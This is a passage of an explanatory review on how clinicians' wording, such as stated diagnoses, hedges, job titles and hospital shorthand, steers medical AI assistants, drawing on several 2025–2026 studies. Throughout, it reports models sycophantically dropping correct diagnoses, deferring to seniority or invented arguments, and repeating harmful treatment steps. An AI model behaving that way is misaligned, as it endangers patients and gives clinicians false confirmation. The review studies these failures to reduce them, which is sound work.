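The Gemini models repeated the fewest harmful steps, but also the fewest helpful ones. After expert input, only 51% to 55% of the expert's good suggestions appeared in most of their runs, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o.

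In the running example, the clinician has directly asked for the harmful next step, doubling the Lasix. Even an assistant that notices the problem may not make it clear enough. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the rest answered the question as asked. The physicians also found that when a patient's question assumed a particular disease, such as lymphoma, models discussed that disease without first asking about the wider symptoms. Ten answers to patients are weak evidence about how assistants answer clinicians, but anyone could easily miss a warning about embolism that came after a paragraph on diuretic doses.

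### When the clinician argues for a diagnosis

The team next looked at what happens when a clinician disputes the assistant's conclusion. They continued the conversations in which the assistant had listed the right diagnosis, and asked it to choose the most likely diagnosis. The clinician then argued for a wrong diagnosis if the assistant had chosen correctly, and for the right one if it hadn't. The arguments usually included five reasons that fitted the facts of the case.

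This gives two measures. Resilience, $R$, is the share of initially correct answers a model keeps when a clinician argues for a wrong one. Corrigibility, $K$, is the share of initially wrong answers a model corrects when a clinician argues for the right one. An ideal assistant would score 100% on both. In practice, models that scored high on one tended to score low on the other:

| | Corrigibility | Resilience | $K/(1-R)$ |
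|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 1.8 |

The last column shows how much a clinician can learn when the assistant switches to the clinician's diagnosis. If the two initially disagree and one of them is right, a switch multiplies the odds that the clinician is right by $K/(1-R)$. This factor is about 1 for GPT-4o and Llama, so a switch gives the clinician almost no evidence. For GPT-5 with reasoning it is 4.2, so a switch, though rare, deserves attention.

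If the assistant continues to disagree, the odds that the clinician is right change by a factor of $(1-K)/R$. This factor is 0.79 for GPT-5 with reasoning, so continued disagreement lowers the odds only slightly. Without reasoning, the factor falls to 0.25, which gives the clinician a serious reason to reconsider.

Which version is more useful depends on how often the clinician is right. If the clinician is right in a share $w$ of these disagreements, the assistant ends up with the right diagnosis in a share $wK + (1-w)R$ of them. With the figures above, the reasoning version of GPT-5 does better when $w$ is below about 40%, and the other version does better above that, so different settings might suit an experienced specialist and a new trainee. This estimate is rough because $K$ and $R$ come from different cases. The cases a strong model gets wrong are likely to be harder than average,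 which could by itself make the model look resistant to correction.

The evidence that reasoning makes a model resilient is weaker than the jump from 54.3% to 93.8% suggests. The GPT-5 without reasoning was a separate release from OpenAI, so the comparison changed the model as well as the amount of reasoning. All the reasoning versions had a corrigibility between 26.3% and 27.5%, with no steady decline as reasoning increased. Claude Opus 4.5 was less resilient with the larger reasoning budgets, at about 57% compared with 66% without extended thinking. Reasoning had a clearer benefit in the earlier experiment, where the loss caused by misleading input shrank from 5.5 points to 1.7 as a single release of GPT-5 moved from minimal to high reasoning.

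In 20 of the 21 variants, the assistant accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than an implausible one. The exception was Llama, which accepted almost any suggestion. GPT-4o followed the general pattern, but in 78.5% of runs it still abandoned the right diagnosis for one that an experienced clinician would hardly have considered.

Giving reasons for the suspected diagnosis had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning dropped a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% when the clinician asserted a diagnosis without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped it in 42.9% of runs with reasons and 73.9% without. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that Sonnet examined explicit reasons critically but treated a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement.

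*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment on general medical questions, in which five openly available models were given false claims in 1.2 million trials. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 8.7% of the time to a bare claim and 5.7% of the time to a claim that cited invented guidelines. When the false claim was part of the opening question, citing invented sources raised the rate at which the models accepted it from 2.0% to 3.1%. The models' recorded reasoning discussed the fake evidence at greater length when it came after an answer. Clinicians therefore can't reliably avoid steering a model by leaving out their reasons.

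### Useful evidence or a contaminated second opinion?

These results can be read as a defence of naming the suspected diagnosis, because a clinician's hypothesis is evidence the assistant should use. The *ROUNDS* experiments support this up to a point. When the researchers described a panel of five clinicians, all seven models became more accurate with each additional clinician who backed the right diagnosis. On the average figures from the Stanford and Microsoft experiment, sharing a list makes the assistant more likely to include the right diagnosis if the probability $p$ that the clinician's list contains it is above about 21%, the point at which $20.4p = 5.4(1-p)$. Most doctors' lists would contain it much more often than that.

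But nearly all of that gain comes when the clinician has already thought of the diagnosis. People seek a second opinion largely in case they have missed something, and when clinicians have missed the diagnosis, including their list makes the assistant worse. In these cases, GPT-5 without reasoning listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time when given the case alone, and 65.1% when also given the clinician's list and next steps.

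How much a suspected diagnosis counts as evidence also depends on what it is based on. If the clinician suspects heart failure after hearing crackles in both lungs but didn't type that finding, "likely CHF exacerbation" gives the assistant new information. If the suspicion rests only on findings already in the query, an assistant that gives it extra weight counts those findings twice. The assistant can't tell these two cases apart, and neither can a clinician who later reads its agreement as independent confirmation.

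Several of the same researchers had earlier tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first, in a trial with 70 doctors that also supplied the typed notes mentioned above. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned some doctors to see a customized GPT-4 system's analysis before giving their own, and others to submit their own first. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the system did.

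The effect on the doctors' own performance was smaller. Average scores were 85% with the system first and 82% with the doctor first, a difference that chance could explain. Both were well above the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the system's analysis first did 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). But Everett and colleagues suspect that when the system goes first, its answer anchors the doctor.

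The German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically formed their own view and then used a language model to check or challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded". This approach is a sensible guard against automation bias, but doctors can still steer the model's answer if they type their view into the query.

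On balance, the evidence suggests that clinicians who want to know what they might have missed should leave their suspected diagnosis out of the question at first. Those who want help choosing between known candidates have good reason to name them.

### How far the findings carry

Other researchers have found similar effects with different cases and methods. In *ROUNDS*, seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases and were then told that experienced clinicians favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct answers with wrong ones, and 87.9% of the replacements matched the suggestion. It withdrew another 43 correct answers without offering a new diagnosis. When the same suggestion came from medically untrained neighbours, only 15 correct answers became wrong. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, from the radiological society RSNA, reports that accuracy on radiology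 questions fell by up to 21.1% with prompts that imitated biased thinking, one of which planted a misleading fact.

A model that changes its diagnosis doesn't always adopt the one the user suggested. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations with patients who held a belief about their illness. They switched to the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations and to a third diagnosis in 19.5%. Much of this switching was apparently a response to being challenged at all. Experiments that only count changed answers would therefore overstate how often models adopt what the user says.

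Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.2. They offered the wrong options of multiple-choice questions one at a time, as a user might raise one theory after another. On difficult cases from *JAMA* journals, GPT-5.2 was only 2.3 points less accurate than when it saw all the options together. But when every option was wrong and the model should have stuck with "none of the above", its success rate fell by 29.5 points. Across the 17 models tested, those that abandoned "none of the above" switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. An assistant that has said the cause is unclear may therefore be easier to sway than one that has committed to a diagnosis.

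None of these experiments measured the effect in routine care. The journal's case records are puzzles in which the obvious answer is often wrong. In a normal clinic, the first suspicion is right much more often and the assistant would frequently have reached it unaided, so naming it probably does less good and less harm on average. The experimental input was also tidy and complete, usually a list of several diagnoses rather than a hurried phrase like "likely CHF exacerbation again". Only the trial by Everett and colleagues measured what doctors did with the answers.

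The models may also have seen some of the published cases during training. The paper's text reports no significant advantage on older cases, but its table shows one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after misleading input. On cases published before the model's training data ended, misleading input made almost no difference (74.8% without it and 75.8% with it). On later cases, the rate fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. Each group has only about 30 cases, and the groups may differ in difficulty, but the pattern suggests that a model is less easily misled on cases it has already seen, which would not help with a new patient.

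The newest models in the main experiment date from around the end of 2025. Its oldest models were the most easily steered, so later ones may well do better. *ROUNDS* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 cases. It was right in 96% of them when four of the five clinicians backed the right diagnosis and in 62% when only one did, so opinion alone still changed many of this newer model's answers. The choice of cases may matter even more than the choice of model, since Ping and colleagues found larger differences between questions than between models.

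### Asking the open question first

The clinician in the running example could begin with the facts and an open question:

> 71M, known CHF with previous exacerbations. SOB since this morning. HR 112, sats 90% on room air, mild ankle swelling. Knee replacement 3 weeks ago. What could explain this, and how would I tell the possibilities apart?

This version keeps the history that "again" conveyed and drops the conclusion. After reading the answer, the clinician can add the hypothesis and the plan:

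> I suspect a CHF exacerbation and was going to double the Lasix. Which findings fit that, which don't, and what should I rule out before changing the dose?

Asking for the assistant's assessment first and naming the suspected diagnosis in a second message is safer than adding "ignore my opinion" to a single message, because the assistant can't repeat a suspicion it hasn't received. The models in the Stanford and Microsoft experiment had instructions to work independently, and they still repeated what they had read.

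The second message can still mislead the assistant. Ping and colleagues found that models accepted a false claim 2.8 times as often when it challenged an earlier answer as when it appeared in the opening question, although they note that an earlier study using the same question collection found the opposite. But the clinician can now compare the second answer with the first. If pulmonary embolism was near the top of the first list and is missing from the second, the clinician should ask which finding ruled it out. The assistant should have no good answer, because the second message contained no new findings.

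If the suspicion rests on something the clinician saw or heard, typing the observation is better than typing the conclusion. "Crackles at both bases, weight up 3 kg this week" gives the assistant evidence it can weigh against the recent operation. Clinical impressions that are hard to put into words can wait for the second message.

Nobody appears to have tested these exact wordings. The extra step isn't always worth the time. For example, a doctor who has confirmed the diagnosis and only needs a dose can name the disease and ask. Opening a new conversation for a new problem is worthwhile because it clears earlier diagnoses from the assistant's input.

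## Hedges, certainty and seniority

The invented clinician wrote "likely CHF exacerbation again", but could have reported the same findings with "definitely CHF", "I'm not sure this is CHF" or "cardiology says CHF". Each implies a different amount of trust in the diagnosis. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. Hedges normally make an opinion count for less, and senior titles make it count for more. Both can be evidence, since people often have reasons for their doubts and specialists are usually right more often than students. But models sometimes respond to a confident tone or a title even when the opinion is wrong.

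### Doubt about a diagnosis and doubt about a finding

"I am not sure it is heart failure" is information about the clinician, while "possible infiltrate" in a chest X-ray report is information about the patient, whose image shows a hazy patch that may not be real. In the running example, such a patch could be pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or lung tissue damaged by a clot. The assistant needs both the radiologist's finding and the radiologist's doubt about it, because leaving out "possible" would present a doubtful finding as a firm one.

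A clinician can tell the two kinds of hedge apart by asking whether the hedge would change if a colleague sent the query. The colleague would keep the radiologist's "possible" but might drop "I am not sure". A clinician who starts with an open question can therefore leave out the suspected diagnosis and any doubts about it, but should copy the hedges in test reports word for word. Software that rewrites queries also has to keep the hedges from test reports.

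Some phrases combine a finding with an interpretation. In "crackles at both bases, probably fluid", the crackles are the finding and the fluid is the interpretation, so "probably" applies only to the fluid.

The experiments below all varied the certainty or rank attached to somebody's opinion, so they provide no direct evidence of how well models handle a hedged finding.

### Assertive opinions and missing findings

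In an early test, Lim, Kang and colleagues (*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, 2025) gave eight models multiple-choice exam questions along with a false opinion from other physicians. The physicians had either "ruled out" the correct answer, in the assertive version, or "considered that the answer might not be" that one, in the hedged version. The researchers also described the physicians as experienced or inexperienced, and the model as a "medical assistant AI" or a "medical expert AI".

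An assertive tone reduced accuracy the most, followed by the physicians' experience. Models with the "expert" label were somewhat less easily misled by false opinions. GPT-4o was the most easily misled, and within the Claude and Gemini families the larger model was more easily misled than the smaller one. Some small open models became slightly more accurate, perhaps because the false opinion named the correct option and so drew attention to it.

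The comparison of tones is flawed because the assertive version implied new evidence as well as greater confidence. To "rule out" a disease usually means that somebody has done a test or an examination, so a model that gave this version more weight was responding as a sensible colleague might.

In a second test, Lim and colleagues removed one type of information from each question. On the exam questions in the MedQA collection, accuracy fell most when they left out the physical examination or the laboratory and diagnostic results. On the harder Medbullets questions, it fell most when they left out the history of the current illness. All these models are now old, but a common kind of clinical query combines the conditions of both tests by stating a conclusion firmly and omitting the findings that led to it. The running example does this to some extent, since it gives a likely diagnosis but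 doesn't say what the clinician heard in the lungs.

### Separating tone from rank

Two of the same researchers later contributed to *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which has a cleaner comparison because every false hint was purely an opinion. A novice or expert physician wrote either "I think the answer is probably A" or "I am confident the answer is A", giving four combinations of seniority and certainty. GPT-4o had picked the most plausible wrong option for each question.

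The models were particularly sensitive to the physician's rank. With extra computation, accuracy on easier questions recovered to about the level the models reached without a hint, but a large gap remained on the hardest questions, which came from a collection called MedXpertQA. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on whatever the user supplies when it is highly uncertain of the answer. If so, rank matters most on the hard questions where a clinician is most likely to want help.

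The best way to use the extra computation also differed between models. One did better with a single longer chain of reasoning, and the other with several attempts, revisions and a vote. These were the only two models tested in this part of the study. Both were open medical models with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

For difficult questions, Oh and colleagues recommend leaving out other people's opinions and giving only neutral, essential information. Their experiment can't fully support that advice because every hint was wrong, so it couldn't show when a colleague's opinion helps.

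### What a title is worth

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested right and wrong advice. They used 308 Medbullets questions and three models: GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5. Each prompt said that a medical student, resident, attending physician or domain specialist had chosen a particular answer, without giving reasons. (A resident is a doctor in training, and an attending physician is a fully qualified one who supervises.) Only the title changed. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 were as follows, with the last column worked out from the published accuracy figures:

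| Title in the prompt | Switched to the clinician's answer | Change in accuracy when the clinician was right | Change in accuracy when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 3.5% | −4.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Resident | 5.4% | +2.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Attending physician | 7.4% | +4.9 points | −0.6 points |
| Domain specialist | 14.4% | +8.8 points | −5.9 points |

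The first column counts only cases where the clinician's answer differed from the model's unaided answer. GPT-4o showed a similar rise, from 2.0% for a student to 12.8% for a specialist. Qwen3.7-plus showed a smaller rise, from 3.1% to 5.8%, and followed attending physicians slightly more often than specialists.

These switching rates look low, but most of the advice was wrong. The researchers appear to have tried all five answer options for each question. In that case, the clinician was right in only about one in twenty of the disagreements with Claude Sonnet 5, and real specialists would do much better than that. The accuracy columns are therefore more useful. If a specialist is right in a share $w$ of cases, mentioning the specialist's answer changes the model's accuracy by

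$$8.8w - 5.9(1-w)$$

points, which is positive when $w$ is above about 40%. On these figures, sharing a real specialist's opinion would usually help. The break-even point could be higher in practice, because a specialist's mistakes are likely to be more plausible, and so more persuasive, than an average wrong option.

More oddly, Claude Sonnet 5 was less accurate when a student suggested the right answer than when nobody offered an opinion, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points in the same situation. Even if a student's opinion is weak evidence, it shouldn't make a model less likely to choose that answer. The losses amount to about 13 of 308 questions for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10 for GPT-4o, so random variation might explain part of them. Still, trainees have some reason to leave their job title out of a query.

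Other details about the clinician had smaller effects. When GPT-4o disagreed with a physician, it switched to the physician's answer 6.4% of the time if the physician was from the US and 4.3% if the physician was from Cameroon. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points when a physician from a rural community hospital gave the right answer, but rose by 3.2 points when the same answer came from a leading academic centre. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose by about the same amount in both cases. A hospital's reputation is very weak evidence about one patient, and a model that relies on it would serve some clinicians worse for no good reason.

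Claims about a clinician's record had a much larger effect. Zhu and colleagues told the models that the physician had been right and the model wrong in all nine previous cases, none of which the models had seen. Claude Sonnet 5 then switched in 16.6% of disagreements, compared with 4.1% when the prompt gave no record. It corrected 69.5% of its errors and abandoned 11.1% of its correct answers. Because the prompt described both records, the result combines the effect of the physician's record with that of the model's own.

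### A specialist's endorsement of the wrong diagnosis

The strongest effect of a professional title in recent models comes from dentistry. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) wrote 200 cases in Turkish, half of them with images, and asked five models for the single most likely diagnosis in free text. One version of each case had no hint, a second added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible wrong diagnosis, and a third said that an oral and maxillofacial radiologist "has stated that this finding is consistent with" the same wrong diagnosis.

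| Correct diagnoses | No hint | Unattributed hint | Specialist's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% |
| All five | 58.8% | 47.8% | 35.5% |

Accuracy fell by 11 points with the unattributed hint and by another 12 when the hint was attributed to the specialist. The second drop may not be entirely due to rank, because "has stated" also sounds firmer than "is thought to be". The researchers asked each question once, so some answers would have changed anyway, but random variation can't easily explain a large fall in all five models.

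Gemini 3 was the most accurate model without a hint, but its accuracy fell the most when a specialist endorsed a wrong diagnosis. This is surprising because Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found that misleading input barely affected Gemini 3 Pro in the Stanford and Microsoft experiment on 61 published cases. But the tasks were quite different, and a model that resists one kind of misleading input may still be misled by another. In the Stanford and Microsoft experiment, the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, and the model could name up to seven diagnoses. In the dental cases, a specialist backed one wrong diagnosis, the model had to pick one, and the researchers left the optional reasoning modes off.

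The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting the drop in accuracy. On average, confidence fell from 89.6% without a hint to 76.7% with the specialist's endorsement, much less than accuracy did. With the endorsement, the models were also about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

Every hint in the dental experiment was wrong, as in the experiment by Oh and colleagues. A general dentist who hears that a radiologist has read the image would also reconsider, usually with good reason. The results show how badly a mistaken specialist can mislead a model, but not whether the models give specialists' opinions too much weight overall.

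Seniority doesn't always have this effect. Geduk and colleagues cite another experiment, in which five leading models were more sycophantic toward users who presented themselves as vulnerable, such as medical students, than toward authority figures. One possible explanation is that a model is lenient with a student who is talking to it but discounts a student's opinion when somebody else reports it. Repetition can also reverse the pattern. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o ten times in a row that it was wrong, it changed a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of cases if the user just disagreed, but in 8.3% if the user claimed to be the senior physician in the specialty.

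### Arguments count for more than titles

Explaining an opinion had more effect on GPT-4o's answers than rank did. GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its errors when a medical student supported the right answer with a sound argument, compared with 36.4% when a specialist gave the right answer without an argument. Rank still made a large difference, as GPT-4o corrected 89.8% of its errors when the same sound argument was attributed to a specialist.

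In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues let GPT-4o answer first and then told it that it was wrong. They used sound arguments for right answers and invented ones for wrong answers:

| What the challenge included | Errors corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a title nor an argument | 19.6% | 1.2% | 16 |
| A title only | 28.3% | 3.8% | 7 |
| An argument only | 93.5% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
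| Both | 97.8% | 38.7% | 2.5 |

The last column gives the factor by which a switch multiplies the odds that the clinician is right, which is $K/(1-R)$ from the discussion of corrigibility and resilience. A bare challenge rarely changed GPT-4o's answer, but when it did, the clinician had probably spotted a real error. After a detailed argument, GPT-4o was much easier to correct, but its agreement was much weaker evidence that the clinician was right. The ratio of 16 is approximate because it is based on about 18 corrected errors and 10 abandoned correct answers.

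GPT-4o also wrote the invented arguments, so they may have been unusually persuasive to it. A tired clinician's reasons for a wrong diagnosis would probably be less polished. Not all models respond to reasons this way. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in more often to a bare assertion than to an explained one.

GPT-4o changed more of its correct answers when the prompt claimed wider support for a wrong one, even without an argument. It changed only 1.4% when one physician named the wrong answer, but 22.0% when three physicians agreed on it and 24.1% when a hospital review committee supported it. When the prompt added that the current guideline supported GPT-4o's original answer, the rate fell to 1.3% or less in every version. GPT-4o could not check that guideline, so the same sentence could presumably stop it from correcting a wrong answer just as well.

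The advice to type observations instead of conclusions therefore also applies to a senior colleague's view. "Cardiology found raised neck veins and crackles" is more useful than "Cardiology thinks it's CHF", which mostly conveys authority.

### Admitting doubt as a remedy

If confident opinions mislead models, saying that an opinion might be wrong could reduce the effect. Lopez and colleagues tested this on the same 61 cases with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one version, they preceded the clinician's list with a statement that began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case". In another, they changed the developer's instructions to describe the user as an inexperienced clinician who was highly prone to mistakes. A third version combined the two.

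| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis listed, case alone | 75.5% | 70.5% | 76.6% |
| Right diagnosis listed, misleading input | 65.1% | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| The same, with the clinician's doubt added | Loss recovered | 73.0% | Loss recovered |
| Right diagnosis ranked first after misleading input | Little or no gain from any remedy | Rose from 35.9% to 43.0% with doubt added | Little or no gain from any remedy |

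"Loss recovered" means that the result no longer differed significantly from that for the case alone. The inexperienced-clinician instruction also removed the loss in all three models. None of the remedies reduced the large benefit of expert input, which suggests that the models still took diagnoses from the clinician's list but also considered others.

The remedies were less successful at putting the right diagnosis first. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly improved. Even with doubt added, it ranked the right diagnosis first less often than when it saw no clinician's list. In the running example, the assistant might add pulmonary embolism to its list but leave heart failure at the top. This would still help if the clinician read the whole list before changing the dose.

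The remedies also made the models less likely to repeat harmful next steps. Averaged over the three models and three remedies, the share of mildly harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs fell from 23.2% to 2.8%. The share fell from 24.2% to 1.2% for moderately harmful steps and from 7.7% to 0.5% for severely harmful ones. For potentially fatal steps it fell only slightly, from 3.7% to 2.9%, but few of those had been repeated that often before the remedies.

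Even with the remedies, GPT-5 repeated many of the most harmful steps. Without a remedy, it repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs. With one, it repeated 37.0% to 51.9%, depending on the remedy. One remedy therefore made the result worse, but only by about three steps, because this category is small. GPT-5 also repeated severely harmful steps about as often with the remedies as without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, repeating at most 18% of the steps at any level of harm.

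The statement of doubt also asked the model for an independent analysis and told it not to let the clinician's reasoning affect its conclusions, so the experiment can't show how much effect "I am not confident" would have had alone. The standing instructions already asked for independence in every condition, but repeating the request next to the clinician's list may have strengthened its effect.

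The paper's printed example, the pernicious anaemia case, raises another doubt because the clinician's suggestions change along with the hedge. Without the hedge, the misleading clinician proposes harmful steps such as discharge with iron tablets. With it, the clinician proposes the expert's steps, a vitamin B12 test and an investigation for autoimmune gastritis, which point towards the right diagnosis. This may be a mistake in the table, but if the researchers ran the test that way, the better suggestions would explain part of the improvement.

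The success of the inexperienced-clinician instruction is stronger evidence that models adjust to how reliable the clinician seems, because the instruction changed the description of the user but not the clinician's text. In a hospital, however, the instruction would be false for many users, and they normally couldn't see it.

A clinician who has real doubts can state them openly while leaving the hedges in the findings intact. In the running example, with an invented X-ray result, the second message might be:

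> Chest X-ray report: possible infiltrate, right base. I suspect a CHF exacerbation, but I'm not confident. Please work through the findings independently and tell me what I could be missing.

### Would a routine hedge keep its effect?

A hospital could automatically add a statement of doubt to every query. Repetition should not weaken the effect if the model is unchanged and starts each conversation afresh, because nothing carries over from earlier queries. Lopez and colleagues in effect tested a routine hedge, since they added it to both expert and misleading lists. The effect could still change when the developer updates the model, especially if the new training data include many queries in which the hedge is boilerplate.

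A routine hedge would also stop carrying information. Suppose clinicians hedge 60% of their wrong diagnoses and 20% of their right ones. A hedge then multiplies the odds that a diagnosis is wrong by

$$\frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{0.6}{0.2} = 3.$$

If one diagnosis in five is wrong overall, the chance of error is 43% for a hedged diagnosis and 11% for an unhedged one. If every diagnosis is hedged, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the assistant has to assume a 20% chance of error for each one and cannot tell a firm opinion from a guess. The hedge may still work as an instruction to look further.

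Clinicians' existing hedges may not be a precise signal either. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians at University of California outpatient clinics signed. In the passages that clinicians reworded, hedges appeared for the first time in 4,803 sections and disappeared completely from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". Overall, the rewording made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain, while about 90% of sections showed no change in certainty.

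These counts are rough, because the list of hedging terms included everyday words such as "or" and "if". The shift towards uncertainty was stronger with one company's software than with the other's, so the hedges in a finished note may partly depend on which product drafted it. The direction of the edits did not clearly differ between primary care and specialist clinics.

Some of the added hedges presumably corrected drafts that sounded too sure. But Zhou and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. An assistant can't determine from "possibly CHF" whether the writer had doubts, was following custom or wanted legal protection. The study didn't check whether the hedged diagnoses were wrong more often than the others, so it doesn't show how much weight a model should give a hedge.

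Lopez and colleagues suggest that interfaces should ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and then add a suitable statement to the query. This would help clinicians who know they are unsure, but it would do little for one who is confident and wrong, such as a doctor who has seen this patient's heart failure flare up several times and has no reason to report uncertainty. An interface could instead ask for an independent analysis with every query, without claiming anything about the clinician's confidence or experience. This request would not misrepresent any user, but it has not yet been tested without an admission of doubt.

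## Abbreviations, local jargon and the style of hospital notes

The query in the running example opens with "71M, known CHF, SOB since this morning", which any hospital doctor can read at a glance. It is written in institutional jargon, meaning the abbreviations, shorthand and note conventions of a particular hospital, specialty or profession. Jargon can distort an assistant's answer if the model misreads a term, if it accepts a false statement that looks like part of a hospital note, or if the wording implies a judgement about the patient. These problems need different remedies. Spelling out "CA" as "cancer" prevents a misreading, for example, but expanding abbreviations does not remove the doubt implied by writing that a patient "claims" to be in pain.

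### How much shorthand hospital notes contain

*Diagnosis decoded* (Frings, Rust and colleagues, 2025) studied 436 discharge summaries from 112 German hospitals. These letters tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. The diagnosis section contained at least one abbreviation in 92.0% of the summaries, and abbreviations made up 14.5% of all the words in these sections. Of the 1,156 different abbreviations, only 151 appeared more than five times. The rare ones were often specific to a specialty, a hospital or even a single physician.

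Two physicians graded the 151 common abbreviations and found 45.7% understandable without any context and another 47.7% with context. These figures exclude the other 1,005 abbreviations, which are presumably harder to interpret. Names for the same condition also varied. For example, diabetes appeared under nine variants across 87 entries, from "DM" to the misspelled "Diabetes Melitas".

Clinicians struggle with each other's shorthand too. For *No BLT*, Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman (2026) collected unfamiliar acronyms from medical records through three hospital ethics committees, and never found out what "AVCOOBTC" and "WOALS" stood for. In one test they review, several specialties interpreted the same set of acronyms. Oncologists did best, with 71.6% correct, and paediatricians did worst, with 55.4%. In another, first-year doctors correctly interpreted 57% of the acronyms from surgical notes,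 and nurses 30%. An assistant that makes some mistakes may therefore still do better than a doctor from another department.

### How a model learns shorthand

A model learns what an abbreviation means from training text where it appears near the full term or in a context that makes its meaning clear. Researchers and patients write a great deal online about "GBM" (glioblastoma, a brain tumour), but hardly anyone outside a hospital writes "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable), where "afebrile" means without fever.

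Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) measured this gap in *Diagnosing our datasets*. They built a test called MedLingo from 100 pieces of jargon in the discharge notes of one Boston hospital, and estimated how often each one appears with its clinical meaning in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Because some terms are ambiguous ("CA" can also mean California), they counted the documents that contained both the short and the full form, had GPT-4o check a sample of up to 500, and scaled the count by the share that used the term with its clinical meaning. They made a second estimate from context alone and kept the larger of the two.

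| Abbreviation | Meaning | Uses in the hospital's notes | Estimated documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| ppx | prophylaxis | 20,231 | 594 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| PRN | as needed | 1,043,282 | 91,284 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Across all 100 terms, frequency in the notes had almost no correlation with frequency in Dolma (0.15, p = 0.13). But frequency in training text matters for accuracy. On an older collection of clinical acronyms, accuracy and training-text frequency had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model.

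Larger models need fewer examples. On MedLingo, the accuracy of the original LLaMA models rose from 54% with 7 billion parameters to 71% with 65 billion. The later Llama 3.3 70B reached 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96%, and only Claude interpreted "AVSS" correctly. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the leading assistants of late 2026 probably misinterpret few terms of this kind and should handle "CHF" and "SOB" correctly.

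The result may not hold at other hospitals. MeLLaMA, which was trained on notes from the same Boston hospital, scored 84%, compared with 61% for the model it was built from. This suggests that models can learn a hospital's shorthand from its notes, although MeLLaMA may have been trained on some of the notes the test was drawn from. A hospital that keeps its notes private can't expect an outside developer's model to have learned its shorthand.

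Even experts make mistakes with abbreviations. In one example the researchers gave the models, "creat" is expanded as "creatine", but a high "creat" in a hospital note normally refers to creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

### One abbreviation, two answers

Some abbreviations that the model recognizes have several meanings. Frings and colleagues note that "CA" can stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or circa. Suppose the clinician in the running example had added "hx CA, on treatment" to the query, where "hx" means "history of". Either carcinoma or coronary artery would fit a 71-year-old man.

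If the assistant reads "CA" as cancer, it will count another risk factor for a clot. Active cancer also adds to the Wells score. The assistant would then probably rank pulmonary embolism first and recommend testing for it before anyone changes the Lasix.

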